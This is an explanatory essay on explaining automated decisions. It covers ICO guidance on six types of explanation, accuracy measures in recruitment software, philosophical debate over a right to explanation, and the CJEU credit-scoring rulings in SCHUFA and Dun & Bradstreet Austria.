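| Fairness | We invited 11% of the men who applied and 9% of the women. We changed the gender on your application as a test, and the result stayed the same. |
| Safety and performance | In tests the software agreed with our recruiters about 88% of applications, but it rejected more than half of the people they would have invited. |
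| Impact | This result affects only this vacancy, and you can apply for others. With four more years of relevant experience you would probably have got an interview. |

The data explanation may be the most useful to her if something went wrong. If the software missed a job because she had put it in an unusual place on her CV, she would see the gap in the data explanation. From the rationale alone, she would learn only that the software had counted three years of experience, and she might assume that the company did not value the rest.

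Suppose the recruiters would have invited 100 of the 600 test candidates. The software picked 60, including 45 of the recruiters' 100. It also rejected 485 people the recruiters would have rejected, so it agreed with them on 530 of the 600 candidates. That is an overall accuracy of 88%, even though the software rejected 55 of the 100 people the recruiters wanted to see.

Companies can easily choose the wrong measure here, and the workbook itself makes an error when it gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of how to measure accuracy. Precision is the share of invited candidates who deserved an invitation, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. A false negative is a suitable candidate whom the software rejects. The company could raise its precision close to 100% by inviting only the five strongest candidates, but it would then reject even more suitable people.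 Precision matters to a manager who wants to avoid wasted interviews, but a rejected candidate needs to know the software's sensitivity, the share of suitable people it finds, which is only 45%.

Even these figures measure only how closely the software matches the recruiters' decisions. The company never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. If its recruiters used to favour graduates of certain universities, software that copied them perfectly would look excellent in the test.

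Few candidates want all six types of explanation in a rejection email. The workbook advises organisations to decide which types matter most in their setting, usually rationale and responsibility, and to offer the others in further layers. It also suggests giving the impact explanation before the decision and treating explanation as a conversation with a competent person.

A company would do well to draft this email before it builds the software. If the model gave extra points to people with a friend inside the company, an honest rationale would have to include that. A manager who would be ashamed to send that explanation has a good reason to remove the input.

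### The guidance in late 2026

Following the guidance is voluntary. *The basics of explaining AI*, its first part, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. Data protection law itself still requires organisations to explain some decisions.

The ICO is reviewing its 2020 guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. It is also writing new guidance on automated decision-making. It consulted on a draft (ICO, 2026) between 31 March and 29 May, and its *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gives winter 2026 for the final version. The page does not list the 2020 guidance, so it does not show when that review will finish. The new draft is stricter about individual decisions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes it as requiring "decision-specific information about the actual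 outcome", which an organisation cannot supply by repeating its privacy notice.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. It had still not appeared in mid-November. In *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies to start assessing their use of AI without waiting for the code. The six types of explanation will probably remain useful whatever the ICO decides, since rejected candidates will have the same questions however the Act is worded.

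### Explaining the decision as well as the prediction

The recruitment software can show why the candidate ranked 84th, but not why that rank was too low for an interview. The company invited 60 people because somebody decided how many hours its managers could spend on interviews. Somebody also decided that no recruiter would read the other 540 applications. LIME and SHAP explain a model's output, so they can't explain these decisions, which people made outside the model.

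Leaders have to be able to explain more than a technical team can tell them. They should know why the organisation wanted a prediction, what it does with the result, which mistakes it chose to accept and what happens when someone objects. Suppose hiring software ranks an applicant 84th and she isn't invited to an interview. If the company had 100 interview places, she would have been invited, even with the same software and the same faults. "The algorithm ranked you 84th" is true, but it leaves out the number of places, which was the only part of the decision the employer made that week.

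The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the part of the 2020 guidance for senior managers, gives them overall responsibility for ensuring that the organisation can explain its system to the people it makes decisions about. They should expect assurances on this from the product manager, who sets the system's requirements and looks after it throughout its life. The compliance team should expect the same assurances, and needs a more detailed understanding if it handles complaints.

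A claim that a model is explainable can reach an organisation's directors without anyone testing it. The developers tell the product manager, who tells the directors, and none of them has read an explanation. A director could easily check by picking three rejected candidates at random and asking to see what the company would tell each of them. If the team needs a month to produce those explanations, the company can't yet explain its decisions.

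### What employers actually tell candidates

The ICO's recent work on recruitment offers the best evidence of whether organisations do any of this. Its findings come from the same conversations with employers that led it to conclude that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* explains that the employers took part voluntarily and that the ICO did not audit them. Those with the worst practices were presumably less likely to volunteer, so practice among employers generally could well be worse than the ICO found.

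The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of the same report, credits several employers with writing privacy policies specifically for recruitment, one with making the information available at various points in the process, and some with including information in their rejection emails. But the ICO saw no substantial evidence that employers were giving candidates meaningful information about the logic of the tools or the likely consequences for them. It also did not see employers telling candidates how accurate the tools were. Of the six types of explanation, rationale, impact and performance were mostly missing.

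Some employers provided a lot of text that told candidates very little. One used a tool that compared each CV and written application with the job profile and gave the candidate a score, which hiring managers used to prioritize candidates. The employer's privacy policy listed candidates' rights correctly, but it described the screening only in broad terms and stated that the process "may be automated". Candidates could not tell from this whether or how software had scored them.

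Other employers had most of the necessary measures in place, but left gaps that could keep candidates from getting a human review. One had candidates play games that measured their behaviour, and used the results to decide automatically whom to interview. The employer disclosed this in a privacy notice that linked to a form for requesting human review, but never directed candidates to the notice. Another used a chatbot for first interviews. It emailed candidates about the decision and their right to human intervention, but had no procedure for handling requests.

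Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision. The ICO says its evidence does not show why. Candidates may have been content or thought a challenge was pointless, but people who do not know that software rejected them also have little reason to ask about it. Few complaints are therefore poor evidence that an employer explains its decisions well.

Much of the failure seems to come from misunderstanding. Many employers believed they had enough human involvement to fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and many assumed that a general privacy notice covered everything. Participants in an ICO roundtable said that employers will not put safeguards in place while they are unsure whether their human involvement counts as meaningful. These employers save money by leaving the question unresolved. The six explanations avoid this problem because they apply to decisions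 people make with the help of AI as well as to fully automated ones.

### When the supplier has the evidence

Most employers do not build their own recruitment software, so the company that rejects the candidate may never have seen the training data, the tests or the code. Under the 2020 guidance, it is still primarily responsible for making sure that the system can produce an explanation. If an off-the-shelf product cannot produce one, the ICO says the buyer may need a second model alongside it, which has all the weaknesses of post-hoc methods. The supplier should also train the buyer's staff to explain results accurately.

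Some employers in the recruitment study just sent candidates to the supplier's privacy information. The ICO considers this poor practice because it suggests the supplier is accountable for the decision, and because the supplier cannot describe how a particular employer uses the tool. The supplier does not know, for example, that this company interviews 60 people and has nobody read the other applications.

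The buyer can provide some of the six explanations alone. It knows who is responsible, how the candidate can ask for a review and what the decision means for her. It can also show her the facts it entered about her. Its account of the rationale depends on whatever reasons the product displays. It largely depends on the supplier for information about the training data and for evidence on fairness and accuracy, and even the supplier's full test results might not be enough. If the supplier tested its product on applicants for office jobs in London, the results are weak evidence of how the product treats applicants for warehouse jobs in Hull. The buyer would have to run its own tests on its own candidates, which it can do without seeing the code.

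Newer systems may widen the gap. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) looks at language models in online advertising and at AI agents that plan and run campaigns. It found that organisations had become more dependent on suppliers for information about how systems handle personal data and comply with the law. The ICO wants organisations to obtain evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, rather than rely only on labels or contractual promises. Advertising differs from recruitment, but an employer whose supplier builds on another company's language model has the same difficulty, and the supplier may not have the evidence either.

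The buyer has the most power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on test results for different groups, the right to run its own tests, notice of any change to the model and a sample explanation for a rejected candidate. But a small council may have little bargaining power with a large supplier, and its staff may not know what to ask for. The ICO is planning guidance for organisations that buy AI tools, including public bodies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*. That could help smaller buyers by giving them a standard list of demands. If a supplier still refuses, and the decision matters as much as a job, the buyer should choose another product, because it couldn't fully explain decisions made with this one.

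### What organisations may keep back

Leslie wants projects to be as open to public scrutiny as possible, except where openness would reveal confidential information or help people game the system. Both exceptions are sound, but an organisation that wants to avoid scrutiny can interpret either very broadly.

The risk of gaming depends on the input. A candidate who learns that experience counts cannot give herself four more years of it, and the employer can check for lies with her previous employers. If she learns that the software searches for the phrase "stakeholder engagement", she can easily add it. Secrecy would protect the keyword search for a while, but the search would still be a bad way to choose staff because it rewards people who happen to use the right phrase. With some inputs, an organisation should hope that people change their behaviour. If a lender tells borrowers that missed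 payments lower their scores, they may miss fewer payments.

The ICO recognises that employers have to balance giving candidates meaningful information about their tools against the risk that candidates will game the process. But it says the information need not be complex or give candidates a way to cheat. It can cover how the employer uses the tool, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. An employer can describe the general criteria before candidates apply and give individual reasons after it has filled the job, when they can no longer affect the result. Those reasons are partly meant to help candidates improve their next application.

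Another objection, from some participants in the ICO's workshops with trade bodies, was that the public did not understand automated decisions, so even "meaningful" information could mean very little to candidates. That may be true of an account of how the software converts text into numbers, but anyone who has applied for work can understand "we read only two jobs on your CV".

Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding information, because it often protects someone other than the organisation. The company can tell the rejected candidate that most people it invited had about seven years of experience, but it should not send her their CVs. Even summary figures can reveal an individual's result. If only two disabled people applied and the company publishes the success rate for disabled applicants, each of them can work out what happened to the other.

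The conflict is sharper in child social care. Leslie's list of inputs includes previous referrals, which are earlier reports to the authorities about the family. A father who asks why the software gave his family a high score has a strong claim to know, since he could lose his children. But a full answer might reveal that his neighbour, or his own daughter, reported him. The social worker can tell him that earlier reports raised the score, and perhaps what they were about, without saying who made them. But if the neighbour reported him because of a grudge, he will be unable to show it.

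Someone else, such as a judge, an inspector or a lawyer who has promised not to pass on the name, must then be able to check what he cannot. The process log makes this possible because the team can restrict an entry to certain readers. The team should also record what it withheld from him, on what grounds, and who approved the decision. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether the authority withheld the information to protect the neighbour or to protect itself.

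## Whether people are owed an explanation: the moral arguments

An authority needs grounds for withholding part of an explanation only if it owed the explanation. Some philosophers think the person affected has a right to an explanation, some think decision-makers owe one mainly to the public, and others deny that there is any general right. This moral question is separate from whether European law already grants such a right. It matters most to people like the refused loan applicant when the law is unclear or doesn't require the lender to explain.

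### The interest in speaking up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues in detail that individuals have this right. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer an accusation nobody will state. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers and decide whom to fire. Fired teachers could find no one to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

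She takes rights to be limits on what decision-makers may do, and she argues for this one as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy* when they deal with hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Nobody could reasonably reject the cost of providing them.
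5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to tell decision-makers what rules one wants, plan around the rules that exist, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh counts private firms among the institutions people cannot avoid if the firms distribute goods that are hard to do without. A loan applicant, for example, can try another lender but may not be able to manage without credit. The argument applies to traditional bureaucracies as much as to software.

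Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. A lender might say that it takes six points off an applicant's score for a missed payment because borrowers who have missed payments default more often. The applicant could then argue that the deduction is too harsh, or that the lender misapplied it. A *causal* explanation describes what generally leads to the results the rule rewards, for example that borrowers who pay by direct debit miss fewer payments. This kind is more useful for planning. Neither kind requires the lender to reveal what its staff were thinking.

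Vredenburgh's causal explanations tell people what actually causes borrowers to repay, unlike the counterfactuals that software produces. A counterfactual might tell an applicant that four more years at the same address would gain her eight points, but those years might do nothing to make her a better borrower. Vredenburgh sees an advantage in causal explanations, because people who know the real causes have less reason to chase stand-ins for them. But if the lender scores the stand-in, good causal advice could make the applicant more reliable without getting her the loan. She also needs to know the lender's rule, which Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers.

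One objection is that people can protect themselves with evidence of wrongdoing alone, which is easier to provide than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in the United States that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint, even though no employer had explained its decision.

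Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score may be a poor sign of it. She has to hear the reason before she can see what is wrong with it. That seems right, but much also depended on the father's expertise. With a full explanation and no lawyer, Behm might still not have complained. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, since she wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates along with their explanations.

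A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone but a specialist. Tailoring every explanation to the person would solve this, but organisations would have to collect far more data and record every detail of every decision. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, and relies on experts to help people apply it.

A general description of how a system works can help people contest its decisions. Robodebt, an Australian government system for detecting overpaid benefits, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. The system would assume she had earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight and demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could contest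 their debts without knowing how the software had processed their own files.

When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert can help with this kind of problem only if she can see the claimant's file, so a right to an explanation also has to cover some facts about the individual case.

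Vredenburgh would let a lender that uses a black-box model explain its decisions with a simpler model that imitates the first. But, as Rudin argued, such an imitation is never completely accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that some explanations will be inaccurate, and makes the standard for explanations depend on the stakes. When the stakes are low, the right to an explanation does not apply. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements may not use a process so opaque that people cannot learn how to meet its rules. When an institution distributes benefits that people compete for, rougher explanations may be enough, provided that all the competitors are equally well placed to use them.

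### Power that the public can check

A lender could satisfy Vredenburgh by explaining itself to applicants and nobody else. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had concentrated on explanations for decision subjects, and that some scholars had criticised this. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community:

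1. Organisations that use computational systems to make decisions about people exercise power over them.
2. Good results are not normally enough to justify power. Its holders must also use it in the right way (*procedural legitimacy*) and have the right to use it (*proper authority*).
3. Neither condition can be met unless the community is able to find out whether it has been met.
4. The community cannot find this out about a computational system unless someone can explain it.
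5. The powerful therefore owe the community explanations.

Lazar supports the claim about power with COMPAS, the tool American courts use to predict rearrest. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of the company that owns COMPAS can influence them by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

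Most of the argument depends on the claim that legitimacy and authority require publicity. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer lottery to appoint a thousand litter constables and keeps no record of the result. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, he cannot show that he was appointed. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority, even though it followed its own procedure. He argues similarly that people do not have an equal relationship with the powerful if they cannot tell whether the powerful treat them as equals.

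One could object that a lender that secretly treats everyone alike still treats them alike. Lazar answers that social relations consist partly in how people understand them, which is more convincing about citizens and their government than about customers and a bank. He avoids this difficulty with a simpler argument that legitimate power has to be open to challenge, and nobody can challenge a breach of the rules that they cannot detect.

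The explanations he has in mind would let citizens judge the system as a whole. They would show which rules it applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised it. An organisation must be able to give these explanations in a form that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but it does not have to send them to everyone. Where secrecy is necessary, it can give them to the public's representatives instead. An army, for example, should explain its targeting software to the civilians who oversee it, though not to the enemy.

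This could leave the applicant with no idea why the lender's model refused her, even if a parliamentary committee knew exactly how it works. Lazar even suggests that someone who receives the right decision through an improper process may have no complaint of her own, although the rest of the community does. He regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his, and the applicant would need that argument to claim an explanation for herself.

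Lazar's argument is also weaker for private companies. He distinguishes power that others exercise in the community's name, on its behalf, or only with its permission. A benefits agency acts in the community's name. An online platform that removes pirated films acts on the community's behalf, because governments have left platforms to enforce copyright law, and Lazar thinks nearly the same standards apply to it as to the agency. An ordinary lender acts only with the community's permission. It would have to show that it is allowed to lend, but Lazar accepts that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it.

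### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, have an argument designed for companies. It starts from the moment when a customer agrees to let a firm use her data:

1. When a firm uses algorithms to process people's data, especially for purposes that nobody can predict, their informed consent is incomplete without an assurance that they can trust the firm.
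2. A firm's readiness to explain afterwards what it did makes a unique contribution to that assurance.
3. A right to an explanation afterwards therefore helps in a unique way to complete their consent.

A firm whose model keeps learning from new data can't say beforehand what the model will infer about each customer, whereas a surgeon can describe a routine operation fairly completely before the patient agrees to it. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Kim and Routledge conclude that such a firm is inviting people to trust it, much as someone making a promise does. People can reasonably accept the invitation only if they have evidence that the firm will answer for what it does.

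They derive two rights from this. The first is a right to a *remedial* explanation, which belongs to anyone the firm has harmed or wronged. When Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card in 2019, he received a credit limit twenty times hers, though they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Compensation alone would not be enough, because Hansson would still not know who was responsible or what needed correcting, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

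Everyone else whose data the firm uses has a right to an *updating* explanation, because trust should change with the evidence. Kim and Routledge compare this to the case of a patient who agreed to have tissue removed and should be able to veto its later use in research. They extend the right to people who never receive a decision, such as web users who prove they are human by picking out traffic lights and may be helping to train military drones. In the invented loan example, the past borrowers whose records produced the six-point deduction could therefore ask what the lender had done with their data.

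The argument's reliance on consent limits it. Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its basis where an organisation does not need consent, as a benefits office often doesn't. Lazar also doubts that agreeing to terms carries much moral weight when the only alternative is to go without the service, and points out that the data one person shares can reveal things about people who never agreed. Promising to explain a decision later does not make consent free if the applicant had to sign the form.

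It is also doubtful that only explanations can reassure customers. An independent audit or a guarantee of compensation could do so too, and Kim and Routledge themselves call the readiness to explain a fitting sign of commitment, "although perhaps not exhaustive". Their best reply would be that an explanation lets a customer judge for herself whether to stay, while with an audit she must also trust the auditor. These arguments concern when trust is reasonable, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations actually make people more trusting.

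### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They consider three popular versions of the right. The first is a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. The second is based on public reason, roughly the idea that the state must justify its power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from them.

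The loan example gives an idea of how such complaints might apply to each version:

- **The specific decision.** If the applicant wants a mistake corrected, she could get that from a right to see her records and have a person look at her case again. An explanation would then be superfluous. If the lender uses a black box, a true explanation of her score may be impossible.
- **Public reason.** A public lender could defend its rule with evidence that the rule is accurate and fair, without explaining how its model arrives at any score.
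- **The whole system.** An auditor who ran thousands of invented applications through the model would probably find discrimination more reliably than applicants who had read a description of it.

Each complaint can be answered, though not always completely. Vredenburgh regards explanation as one of several rights that depend on one another, because an explanation is useless without an appeals process and people need an explanation to know whether to appeal. The applicant might look through pages of records without realising that the two years at her address mattered. Lazar would answer the public-reason complaint by saying that a justification shows only that a decision was acceptable, not how the lender reached it or whether the lender had the authority to make it. The point about audits is harder to answer, but it is a reason to have audits as well as explanations, not to replace explanations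 with audits.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Yet mistakes that only an explanation would reveal are hard to count, and rarity would not rule out a right anyway. Most people never face a criminal charge, but everyone has a right to a defence. If the cases are scattered and nobody can identify them beforehand, a general duty to explain may be the only way to cover them. The disagreement is then about how burdensome that duty would be.

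Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. For example, a government might rely on a climate model that few citizens understand when it decides which towns get flood defences, and hardly anyone claims a personal right to have the model explained. This objection works against people who think software is special, but it is weaker against Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any opaque institution that people cannot avoid. She could accept that a family whose street the government left unprotected should be able to learn why.

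Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is similarly sceptical. She argues that what people want from these explanations may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes would reveal that a lender refuses too many good borrowers, but would not help one of those borrowers show that she was a good borrower.

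### When good judgement is hard to explain

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz take on Vredenburgh's premises more directly. They examine whether the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right, and argue that it cannot:

1. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth, and *verifiable*, meaning that others can check it independently.
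2. In open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria instead of setting them in advance, these demands conflict with accuracy.
3. Requiring such "thick" explanations would therefore systematically make decisions worse.
4. The interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to them.

A director who auditions 50 actors may discover what the part needs while she watches them. She might choose one because of the way he handled a silence. That may be her true reason, but the other 49 cannot check it. If she had to give a reason they could check, she might cite his ten years of experience, even though that was not why she chose him. Or she might start choosing actors by experience and end up with a worse cast. Cordasco and Véliz see the same problem in AI systems. A hiring model, for instance, might pick up a pattern that nobody had thought to list,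 and lose accuracy if its owner restricted it to criteria that candidates could check.

They still think organisations sometimes owe people thick explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than Karlan and Kugelberg's, and it does not rule out Kim and Routledge's approach.

The argument does not obviously apply to the loan. A lender may use data to discover which facts predict repayment, but it knows from the start that it wants repayment, and it can check its predictions against whether borrowers repay. Rudin's work also suggests that simple models perform about as well as complex ones on this kind of data.

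Vredenburgh's paper suggests a reply for decisions that really are open-ended. The right she defends is to the general rules and the reasons for them, so the director would only have to say what she was looking for. Cordasco and Véliz could answer that "stage presence" is too vague for anyone to check. Vredenburgh could also accept some loss of accuracy, since she requires only that the loss be tolerable. Cordasco and Véliz would then have to show that the loss is large, not merely that there is one.

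This would be difficult to show, because accuracy is hardest to measure in open-ended decisions. The director never sees how the other 49 would have played the part. A prejudiced hunch can feel just like an insightful one to the person who has it, and asking for reasons is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

If people put up with a director's unexplained judgement, they may be applying a double standard when they demand more from software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this charge. They support a right to explanation and object only to the form that some people want it to take:

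1. Many proposals for explainable AI ask for an account of a system's inner workings.
2. Human decision-makers cannot give such an account of their own minds.
3. People nevertheless accept human decisions that come with *practical reasons*, meaning a few sentences about the considerations that justified them.
4. Practical reasons should therefore be enough for algorithms too.

They give plenty of evidence about human minds. People assessing whether someone will repay a loan often use hunches that they can't put into words. One researcher they quote says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one. People are also often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A team of psychologists, whose work the British Psychological Society discusses, adds that holding more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than less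 accurate humans could harm social welfare. The society's article notes that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the right kind of explanation. Someone can explain a chess computer's move from the *design stance*, by describing how its program works, or from the *intentional stance*, by treating it as a rational player that moved its queen to protect its king. They want algorithmic decisions explained from the intentional stance. The applicant would learn that her low income and recent change of address counted against her, but nothing about the layers of a network.

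Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. They base one on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's stability system a wrong reading, and the system pushed the nose down. Explained from the intentional stance, the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. That explanation doesn't help anyone who wants to prevent another crash, because they need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

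Design explanations can matter for people too. Some neurological disorders make patients swear involuntarily, and it would be a mistake to say they wanted to insult someone. But scientists understand the brain's design far less than engineers understand most algorithms, and they cannot easily change it. Engineers choose how an algorithm works, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard of transparency than people, though other considerations can override this.

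Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models' decisions cannot be explained by practical reasons. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures, and whose answer depends on a feature such as x₁⁷ × 1/x₂³ × x₄ × ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. A simpler model could give a readable approximation, but nobody could verify that it captured the real feature. They think only a design explanation is possible for such models.

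The crash shows that investigators need design explanations, but it does not show that the loan applicant needs them. Zerilli and colleagues may be right about what to tell her but wrong about what to tell an auditor. The argument about dogs also raises a problem for her. If a lender's model were opaque in this way, describing its layers would not tell her why she was refused. Where she has a right to reasons, the better conclusion is that the lender should not use that model.

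Lazar questions whether the privacy of human minds matters. An institution can explain what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they treated like cases alike, without knowing what went on in anyone's head. Strandburg's defence of institutional reason-giving supports this argument. On this view, human and automated decisions are held to the same standard, and a bank whose officers favour well-dressed applicants fails it too.

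### The loan, the job and the diagnosis

The table applies the main positions to three cases. Vredenburgh discusses credit and hiring, and Lazar discusses medicine, but most of the other entries are inferences from the arguments.

| Position | Refused loan | Rejected job application | Cancer diagnosis by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The lender owes her its rule and its reasons | A general account is usually enough, and more if there are signs of discrimination | The hospital owes her its rule if the result decides who gets treatment |
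| Lazar | A weak duty, because the lender is private | Strong for a public employer, weak for a private one | Opacity may be tolerable |
| Kim and Routledge | Yes, because she let the lender use her data | Yes, on the same ground | Yes, including later uses of her scan |
| Karlan and Kugelberg | Usually no right, and other remedies may work better | The same | The same |
| Cordasco and Véliz | The conflict with accuracy is probably small | Self-advocacy is not enough, but law or fairness may be | Probably small, since later tests can confirm the result |
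| Zerilli and colleagues | The reasons a good loan officer would give | The reasons a good recruiter would give | The reasons a good doctor would give |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Design details too, where they matter | The same | Design details especially, if nobody can interpret the network |

The loan is the best case for a right to an explanation. The stakes are high, the lender knows what it is trying to predict, and a formula with three inputs takes almost no effort to explain. Someone who agrees with Karlan and Kugelberg could still say that access to records and a human review would serve the applicant just as well. But she would make better use of both if she knew the formula, and it is hard to see what the lender would lose by telling her.

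Vredenburgh asks less of employers because a single rejection usually matters less than a refusal of credit. That reasoning depends on employers choosing differently from one another. If forty employers use the same personality test, each can say that its own decision was minor, but together they keep someone like Behm out of work. The company that sells the test then has the kind of concentrated power that worries Lazar about COMPAS. The duty to explain should therefore grow with the number of employers that use the same test, and much of it should fall on the seller.

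The diagnosis is different because a patient can't plan to meet the criteria for health the way a borrower can plan to raise her score. The patient wants to know whether to believe the result and what to do about it. Lazar considers the objection that most people would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has three features that many other uses of power lack: trials can verify the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well.

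Those features can disappear without any change to the software. Suppose the hospital can perform only 200 biopsies a month and offers them to patients whose scans score above 70. The interests of a patient who scores 68 no longer fully match those of the hospital, which has to consider everyone else on the list. Her position is now much like the loan applicant's, and she could not learn why the hospital set the cut-off at 70 even from a perfect trial of the detector.

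## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

In the European Union, the law can give a refused borrower a right to an explanation. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, although lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained one. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision.

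Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a binding right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" isn't in Article 22. It appears only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the GDPR but doesn't create duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has settled much of the disagreement in two cases about credit scores.

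### When a score is itself a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) concerned a bank that had refused someone a loan because of a credit score from SCHUFA. On a narrow reading of the GDPR, SCHUFA had only supplied a score and had not made a decision. The bank would then have to explain the refusal without knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

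Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as calling this a "lacuna in legal protection". They noted that the bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. They held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Suppose a credit bureau gives the refused applicant a score of 42, and the lender turns down 98 of every 100 people who score below 50. The bureau has then made a decision about her and must explain it. If loan officers instead read the files and approve 40 of those 100 people, she probably has no right to an explanation from either company. The ruling does not define where between these cases a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. It also makes the bureau's duties depend on how lenders use its scores, which the bureau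 may not know.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract that cost 10 euros a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

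In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour, but the company still told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then refused to do so because it thought the company had done enough. CK challenged the city in the Vienna Administrative Court.

To enforce the ruling, the Vienna court had to work out what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert said the company would have to give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earn the same value, like SCHUFA's bands for time at an address. So that CK could check the answer, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

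CK had good reason to want the assessment checked. The information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information must contain to count as "meaningful", and whether it must be enough for someone to contest the decision and check that the explanation is true. It also asked what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

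### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies among the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions ask for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for important information. The English "meaningful" can imply that the information is both understandable and worth having. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't pick the least demanding one.

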